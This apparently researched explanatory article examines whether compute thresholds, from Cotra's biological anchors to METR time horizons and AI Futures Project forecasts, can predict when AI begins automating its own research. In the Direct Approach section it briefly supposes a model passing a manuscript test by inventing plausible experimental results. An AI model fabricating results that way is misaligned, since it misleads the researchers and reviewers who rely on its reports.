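# Do compute thresholds predict when AI systems could begin self-improvement?

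## What a compute threshold is and when self-improvement begins

A compute threshold is the amount of computing power at which a forecaster expects AI systems to gain a particular ability, in this case the ability to do AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Compute thresholds are one way to estimate when it could begin. If ability depends on how much computation goes into training a system, and chips, data centres and better algorithms add to that computation at a known rate, then anyone who knows the required amount can work out the year.

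### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and a cluster half as fast would need 200 days to perform as many.

AI developers use this computing power in three ways. Training compute is the total used to make a model. It includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward it for solving problems and being useful. Experiment compute goes to research runs that test ideas. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or work as research assistants inside the company.

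Thresholds usually refer to training compute alone. Compute for experiments and inference also affects when self-improvement could begin, because new algorithms come out of experiments and AI systems doing research run on inference compute. AI Futures Project had earlier treated labour as the only input to software research. Adding experiment compute in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) delayed its forecast date for superhuman coding by about a year.

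### Scaling laws and effective compute

The link between training compute and ability rests on scaling laws. Researchers found that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, with each tenfold increase cutting the loss by a roughly constant proportion. A developer can therefore fit the curve on small models and estimate a large model's loss before training it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the scaling law does not show how low the loss must fall before a model can run a research project, so forecasters have to estimate that by analogy or extrapolation.

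More compute is also not the only way to a better model. Better algorithms and better data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines software progress by that saving. Suppose a new training method matches last year's best model with a fifth of the compute. Then a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method is worth 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the old kind. Forecasters call the adjusted figure effective compute:

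effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency equals 1 in some base year, so an effective-compute figure means little unless the forecaster names the year.

The multiplication is a simplification because the proportion of compute that a new method saves can vary with the size of the run. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage in compute efficiency was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A single number for software efficiency is therefore accurate only for runs of similar size.

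Judging "the same ability" also requires some test of ability. AI Futures Project acknowledged this in August 2026, when it replaced effective compute with an index of benchmark scores as the default display on its forecasting site. It added that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The group's model still runs on effective compute.

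### Four events with one name

People use "the start of self-improvement" to refer to at least four different events, and a threshold that predicts well when one of them will happen may be useless for predicting another.

The mildest is a measurable speed-up, in which a developer makes progress faster with AI help than it would without. By that standard, self-improvement has begun. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to company data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI with some 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the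 benchmarks. Because speed-ups vary in size, anyone who wants a compute threshold for one must first choose how large a speed-up counts.

A stricter milestone is the Automated Coder. Under AI Futures Project's definition, an AI qualifies if the leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could therefore qualify without writing every line of code, and people may still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

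A Superhuman AI Researcher also makes those decisions, using a skill AI Futures Project calls research taste: setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An AI at this level matches the best human researcher in taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again define the level by a company's choice, this time between relying on AI researchers alone and keeping the world's best human team without AI. They forecast in November 2026 that such a system will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

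Even full automation does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. For that, the loop from better AI to better software and back to better AI has to sustain itself without more hardware, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the initial speed-up, which automation brings in any case, from what comes after it. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If it less than doubles it, progress slows down again after the jump. (Forethought also describes loops that run through chip design and chip factories, but these need new hardware and take longer to turn.)

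Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of doublings of software efficiency produced by each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce that the same chips can run. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before and progress keeps accelerating, while at 0.4 each takes about 2.8 times as long and progress keeps slowing.

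Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50%. AI Futures Project, considering only gains in research taste, found that successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. Neither figure depends on how many FLOP it takes to train a Superhuman AI Researcher, so a forecaster could know that amount exactly and still not know whether the loop will sustain itself. Some models exclude the loop by assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat spending on compute as the driver of algorithmic progress, and they point out that this rules out a software-only explosion.

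### From a threshold to a date

Call present effective compute E₀, the required amount E*, and the yearly growth factor g. After t years the leading model has effective compute of E₀ × g^t. Setting that equal to E* and solving for t gives the formula behind every compute-based date:

years to threshold = log(E* / E₀) / log(g)

More elaborate forecasts let g change from year to year and attach probabilities to each input. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, for example, combines investment in training with the price-performance of hardware to get the physical FLOP available in a given year. It then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with an estimated requirement to produce a probability for each year.

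METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, describes these inputs as "basically educated guesses". If the threshold is 1,000 times present effective compute, these rates would reach it in log(1,000) / log(13), or about 2.7, years. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps and growth rates.

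| Yearly growth of effective compute | Threshold at 10 times the present level | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13-fold (hardware 2.6 × software 5) | 0.9 years | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 2.6-fold (hardware alone) | 2.4 years | 7.2 years | 14.5 years |

The column for a tenfold gap also shows how far the date moves if the threshold is wrong by a factor of ten, which is about 0.9 years at 13-fold growth and about 2.1 years at 3-fold growth. Two forecasters who both expect fast growth can therefore disagree about the threshold by a factor of a hundred and still name dates less than two years apart.

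The growth rate matters more when the gap is wider. With a million-fold gap, growth of 3-fold a year instead of 13-fold delays the date by about seven years. At 13-fold growth, the threshold would have to be eight orders of magnitude higher to cause the same delay. The growth rate is also poorly known. Epoch AI's essay gives an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year for software progress. If hardware growth stays at 2.6-fold a year, growing by an order of magnitude takes between 0.5 and 1.4 years.

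The formula also assumes that g stays constant until the threshold, which is doubtful because g could fall or rise. In METR's model, compute growth slows to 2-fold in 2030 and keeps falling after that. But once AI measurably speeds up research, software efficiency grows faster, and the later milestones arrive sooner than the formula predicts.

The same model can be used to see how far apart two meanings of self-improvement may lie. In it, the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute E:

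f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

Here E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply automation rises after that. People do whatever AI cannot, so the speed-up of their labour is 1 / (1 − f), which comes to 2-fold at half automation and 100-fold at 99%. (Total research output rises by less, since the model also counts compute as an input to research.)

Solving for E shows that 99% automation takes 99^(1/v) times the effective compute of half automation. METR's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the multiple is between about 1,000 and 240 million. If effective compute grew steadily at 13-fold a year, going from half to 99% automation would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. Even if the threshold for half automation were known exactly, the date of 99% automation would still be uncertain by about five years.

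### Forecasts, laws and the rival views

Unlike a threshold used to forecast self-improvement, a legal compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a law places duties on a developer, such as the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act or the 10^26 that also appears in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). These laws count physical FLOP and don't adjust for better software. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using such a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, because compute is not a precise measure of how harmful a model may be. A filter can be useful even if it misses some models that matter and catches some that don't, since regulators look more closely at the models it catches. A forecast has no second stage to correct such errors, so a wrong threshold gives a wrong date.

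People disagree about whether anyone can estimate the required amount of compute accurately. Forecasters such as AI Futures Project hold that the human brain or the record of existing systems can be used to estimate the effective compute a milestone requires, closely enough to give a useful range of dates. Critics reply that better algorithms keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given ability, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists among the limitations of any fixed figure. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which would make a developer's research budget matter more than the size of any one training run. Others would measure capability directly. Kaplan discusses one such proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements,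 and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

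## Estimating the required compute from the human brain

The oldest way to estimate a compute threshold is to ask how fast the human brain computes. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated about 10^13 operations per second in *Mind Children* (1988) and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a figure of 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, extrapolated the same growth in computing and estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2028.

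Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s and Kurzweil's in 2011, but nobody had human-level AI. The brain's speed is at best a guide to the compute needed to run such a system, and a forecaster also needs to know how much is needed to train one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train "transformative AI" if researchers had only the algorithms of 2020 and a few years to design the training run. She defined transformative AI as AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. An automated scientist would qualify, so her target overlaps with the Superhuman AI Researcher, but a model could also qualify by automating ordinary jobs.

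She began with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing between 0.1 and 2 times a second, and her central estimate for the whole brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She allowed the artificial model ten times as much, since human designs would probably be less efficient than nature's. Based on existing neural networks, she then estimated that a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

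The training cost follows from a product of three terms:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to determine whether an attempt went well. D is the number of attempts the model must learn from, and it grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8.

Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10^11 FLOP per second, 3 × 10^9 parameters and an hour of play per attempt. The model would need about 6.5 × 10^10 attempts, so training it would take 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

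Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. If training has to copy this process, each attempt could last a year. Developers might avoid such long attempts by having models imitate experts, asking people to rate individual steps, or breaking long problems into short ones. Cotra therefore used three ranges for the horizon, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The longest requires about ten million times as much compute as the shortest.

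She added three anchors that depend on biology in other ways:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because models need far more data than people. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.
- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so perhaps a model needs only that many parameters to learn efficiently over long horizons.
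- **Evolution.** Cotra took the average ancestor to be a creature like a nematode worm, with 10^21 of them alive at a time and each performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Over the 10^16 seconds or so since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The table lists the anchors by cost, with the probability Cotra gave each.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
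| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

The lifetime figure is ten times higher than the calculation alone gives because Cotra cut off the low end of every distribution. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, so she ruled out anything below that and gave less weight to values up to 10^27. She chose the probabilities by judgement.

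To estimate dates, she forecast how fast effective compute would grow. According to a later report from Open Philanthropy, she assumed that FLOP per dollar and software efficiency would each double every 2.5 years, while spending on the largest training run would rise to about $200 billion and then grow by 3% a year. Once spending growth slows to that rate, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year, so another order of magnitude takes nearly four years. If the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

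Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports Cotra's original forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave the original median as roughly 2050.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI turned into a forecasting model in 2023, gets its requirement from a scaling law instead of the brain. The law gives pretraining loss L for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (word fragments) of text:

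L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between L and E measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing. As the gap shrinks, a judge has to read more text to tell the two apart. For an ideal judge, the amount of text needed is inversely proportional to the gap.

This lets a forecaster estimate which tasks a model with a given loss could do. Epoch AI's researchers proposed that AI would be transformative once human judges could not reliably distinguish its scientific manuscripts from real ones. They put the necessary length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens; an average paper has about 5,600. They also assumed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell the difference, so a model could pass with a higher loss.

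The estimate is extremely sensitive to both numbers. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, these exponents imply that ten times the compute shrinks the gap by only about 30%. Doubling the length at which a model passes then takes around 90 times the compute. Going from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens raises the required compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, which is also the difference between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. The factor of 53 lowers the requirement by about 11 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI took this factor from an internal poll and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter of all.

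Epoch AI regarded the result as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate reasoning that use less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moved the requirement towards 10^25 FLOP, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. The median date was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, but the 90th percentile was 2084. Epoch AI said these outputs were not its overall view.

The figure may also not be an upper bound for research, because a judge who sees only a manuscript cannot tell whether its experiments took place. A model might pass by inventing plausible results and still be unable to run a research project.

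### Davidson's takeoff model

Neither forecast accounted for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson included this effect in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), where he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably hand the task to it within a year of deciding to.

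Davidson's best guess was that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 effective FLOP and automating 100% would take 10^36, with 2020 as the base year. He took the distribution for the higher figure from Cotra and raised it tenfold because full automation is a harder target than transformative AI. His evidence for the gap of four orders of magnitude was indirect. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. Differences in human brain size implied two. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

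At each step, the simulation multiplies spending on the largest training run by FLOP per dollar and by software efficiency to get effective compute, which determines the share of tasks AI can do. AI labour then adds to human labour in software and chip research, and the resulting improvements raise effective compute in the next step. Software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for every doubling of cumulative software research.

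As in METR's model, handing a share x of the tasks to AI speeds up human labour by 1 / (1 − x), and in Davidson's model yearly research output rises by at least that much. Output can rise further because AI can do its own tasks in much larger quantities, but the tasks left to people hold back the total. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, the ceiling is 1 / (1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and 1.95. (Software research in the model also needs compute for experiments, which can slow it down.)

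With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap would take about 12 years through rising human investment alone, and about five with automation. When he drew the inputs at random in 10,000 simulations, the median date for full automation was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gave for Cotra's method.

For the start of self-improvement, the lower end of the gap matters more than the 10^36 required for full automation. Davidson assumed that research on software and chips would be easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it might do 40% of the tasks in that research, which would raise research output at least 1.7-fold. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of compute.

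Davidson also found that the threshold depends on inference compute. By the time developers could afford a training run of 10^36 effective FLOP, they would have enough hardware to run trillions of copies of the resulting system. They might get the same work out of a weaker model by running more copies or running each copy for longer. He estimated that this could cut the training compute required by one to three orders of magnitude and would bring his best-guess date forward by about five years.

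Epoch AI developed the economic side further in GATE, a model it published in March 2025. Training compute also determines how much work AI can automate in GATE, but investors choose how much to spend on compute based on the returns they expect from automation.

### How the dates moved

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, as Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Crox raised the yearly growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold. He also cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, measured against the software of 2022. He based the new requirement on AI systems of late 2024 instead of the brain. He judged that these systems could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, placed them at around 10^27 effective FLOP, and worked upwards using Davidson's gap.

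The table shows how each change affects the date. The last column uses the constant-growth formula from the previous section, starting from a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Yearly growth | Full automation in Davidson's model | Date at constant growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^36 | 2.5-fold | 2040 | 2051 |
| 10^36 | 12-fold | late 2034 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 2.5-fold | 2032 | 2042 |
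| 2 × 10^32 | 12-fold | late 2028 | 2029 |

Together the two revisions bring the date in Davidson's model forward by about 11 years. Faster growth accounts for five of those years if applied first and three if applied second, while the lower requirement accounts for eight if applied first and six if applied second. Averaged over the two orders, growth accounts for about four years and the requirement for about seven.

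At constant growth, the proportions are reversed, and faster growth accounts for about 15 of 22 years. This is probably because training runs in Davidson's model cannot keep growing 12-fold a year, as they soon take up the largest share of the world's AI chips that the model allows. A lower requirement also brings forward both the help from AI and the surge of investment that Davidson expected once AI could do 6% of tasks.

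Cotra's forecast had no such feedback, so an error in the growth rate affected it more. Alexander concludes that she and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but expected software efficiency to rise by 30% a year when it rose by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise for a narrow benchmark more easily. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like that benchmark. Cotra had acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

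By Alexander's figures, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (The expected rate in Crox's update is lower, at 2.5-fold.) If effective compute grew constantly at each rate from the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, it would reach Cotra's anchors in the following years.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
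| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Growth of 10.7-fold a year is unlikely to last until 2037, so the later dates in the right-hand column are too early. Even so, Cotra assigned half of her probability to the short and medium horizons combined, and the choice between those two changes the date by only about three years at the faster rate.

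### Is the brain a useful guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of danger from advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new technique to make the FLOP calculations irrelevant. His case against the anchors was strong. Even if neuroscientists knew the brain's speed exactly, the compute needed for training would still depend on which biological process training resembles. A lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP before any adjustment and evolution takes 10^41, and measuring synapses cannot settle which is closer. Cotra herself noted that AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had used less computation than evolution performs in a second. If training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

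Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. He accepted most of the specific weaknesses others had pointed out, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was still useful for setting limits. That claim is more modest than a median of 2050, and the evidence since 2020 supports it better. The high anchors give a reason to think that some affordable amount of compute will be enough if growth continues, but they give little indication of whether that will happen in 2028 or 2045.

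Alexander points out that the high and low anchors roughly cancel despite their enormous spread, so a forecaster who used only the medium-horizon anchor would get almost the same date. A bad anchor at either end therefore has little effect on the average. But anyone who had simply guessed 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP would have done equally well, which makes it hard to credit the biology for the forecast.

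Alexander also argues that we can already rule out the short-horizon anchor, because by early 2026 AI could do tasks that take people hours but still wasn't capable enough for serious self-improvement. This seems to mix up two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets feedback, while Alexander's is the length of the tasks the trained model can do. Cotra thought skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. If models trained largely by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, and so for a lower compute requirement.

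The best defence of these methods is that they beat expert intuition, and Cotra's method did so in predicting what would drive progress. She expected AI to improve mainly through more compute and steadily better algorithms, while Yudkowsky expected a change of paradigm, and so far she has been right. But her median date of 2050 now looks less accurate than 2030, on which Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds, though not altogether seriously. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

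One advantage of a model over a hunch is that other people can find and replace a faulty input, as Crox did. But the published probabilities barely reflected the possibility that an input might be so far off. They put the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecasts at less than 10%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified a likely cause when he criticised Cotra's model for treating the rates of hardware and software progress as fixed numbers. Using a wide range for software progress would have put more weight on early dates, even with every anchor unchanged.

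## Estimating the required compute from current AI performance

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so forecasters can estimate the required compute from AI performance instead of starting from the brain. They can estimate how much of this work AI systems do, see how that amount rises with effective compute, and extrapolate to the level a milestone requires. Crox had already moved towards this method when he based his estimate of the required compute on the AI systems of late 2024. AI Futures Project adopted it fully in December 2025, arguing that benchmark trends had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

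Cotra had to estimate the required compute in absolute FLOP, and her anchors spanned 13 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who starts from current systems avoids this large source of error by estimating only how much more compute the milestone would require, although that estimate still depends on the trend they choose to extrapolate.

### Time horizon as a measure of distance

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 extrapolates the time horizons of AI agents. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures these by giving agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paying skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks while being timed. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted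 chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An AI with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so they work more like new hires than experienced staff. Agents also do worse on messier tasks. An Automated Coder would therefore probably need a horizon much longer than an ordinary programming task, but nobody knows how much longer. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the model's builders, estimated the required horizon at 80% reliability as three years and about 125 years of human work, respectively.

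To turn such a requirement into a compute threshold, the forecasters first convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. They simulate how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research. They then extend the trend until it reaches the required horizon, and the effective compute at that point is the threshold. In August 2026, they dropped the assumption that people had done all the research, because AI's help had become too large to ignore and leaving it out made the forecast dates too early.

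The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much additional compute as the last. Suppose the next doubling takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after it d × τ, the one after that d² × τ, and so on. Then n doublings take

orders of magnitude = τ × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

If d is 1, every doubling takes the same number of orders of magnitude of compute, so the total is n × τ. If d is below 1, each doubling takes fewer than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute. AI Futures Project's median estimate for d is 0.92, so an infinite horizon would take 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the next doubling.

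The table shows the dates this implies, assuming an 80% horizon of one hour today, four months for the next doubling, constant growth in effective compute and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | d = 0.92 | d = 1 | d = 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| One year | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 100 years | 3.2 years | 5.9 years | 9.1 years |
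| Infinite | 4.2 years | never | never |

Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon might be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need a 100-year horizon. The choice between these horizons changes the date by little more than a year when d is 0.92, but by about six years when d is 1.05.

AI Futures Project gives two arguments for a value below 1. First, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon, and if building such an AI takes a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, very long tasks all require planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialised knowledge, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 may take less new ability than extending it from one minute to two.

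As one commenter on the model pointed out, the infinite-horizon argument is about the horizon measure, not how soon AI becomes capable. Even if horizons rise sharply just before AI overtakes people, that could happen in 2028 or in 2045, and the argument is no reason to expect one date over the other.

Measurements so far suggest that d is near 1. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. Whitfill and colleagues tested the relation to compute more directly in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their horizons come mainly from training compute. Over about four orders of magnitude, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute,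 as it would if d were 1. The rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models, but less so after the researchers corrected for how each model divided its compute between parameters and data. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also cannot rule out a speed-up at horizons of months or years, and METR warns that its present tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

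If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the dates in the table are the same whether that rate is 5-fold or 50-fold a year. A forecaster who overestimates the growth rate also overestimates the threshold in the same proportion, so the two errors cancel out. A compute threshold adds information only when the growth rate changes, either because companies cannot keep adding hardware as quickly or because AI speeds up research. For example, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and found that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

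### From coding to research taste

Once the forecasters have a threshold for the Automated Coder, they fit an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve has to match their estimate of how much AI helps programmers today and reach 100% at the threshold. By default it levels off at 105%, because a curve that leveled off at 100% would never reach it. They also assume that extra work on one kind of coding task barely makes up for a shortage of another, so the tasks left to people limit total output, as in Davidson's model.

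Automated coding lets a company implement experiments faster, but someone still has to choose them well. The model represents this skill, research taste, as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Lifland estimated in December that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much value as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI gradually replaces the researchers it surpasses, starting with the worst. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first and then faster.

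Research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. It raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute, and better software in turn improves taste. How quickly this feedback loop leads from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how fast it improves after that.

The forecasters had less evidence on research taste than on coding. They had no trend in taste to extrapolate, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. By August 2026 they had seen early results from a test of research taste that P-Zero Research was developing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as expert humans on its verifiable tasks, so Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. But a test with verifiable answers probably leaves out much of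 what makes a research direction good, so the threshold for a Superhuman AI Researcher remains less certain than the one for an Automated Coder.

With Lifland's inputs, the December model predicted that the Automated Coder would arrive in late 2030. He moved his forecast to 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. When he replaced accelerating horizon growth with exponential growth, the model predicted 2034, or 2030 if he used the doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems.

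These dates were later than those in *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The scenario's model had forecast a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger system than an Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model moved that milestone about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from assuming that AI helps less before coding is fully automated. The older model also did not properly account for diminishing returns, so a lasting twofold speed-up of research permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency.

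*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again, bringing Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. After new measurements, Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how fast horizons were doubling from every 5.5 months to every 4. He also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Under the assumptions of the table above, with d at 0.92, the shorter doubling time brings a one-year horizon forward by about 11 months and the lower requirement saves about three, so most of the change came from the new measurements.

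### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizon alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If U₀ is uplift today and U* is the uplift of an Automated Coder, then

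months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

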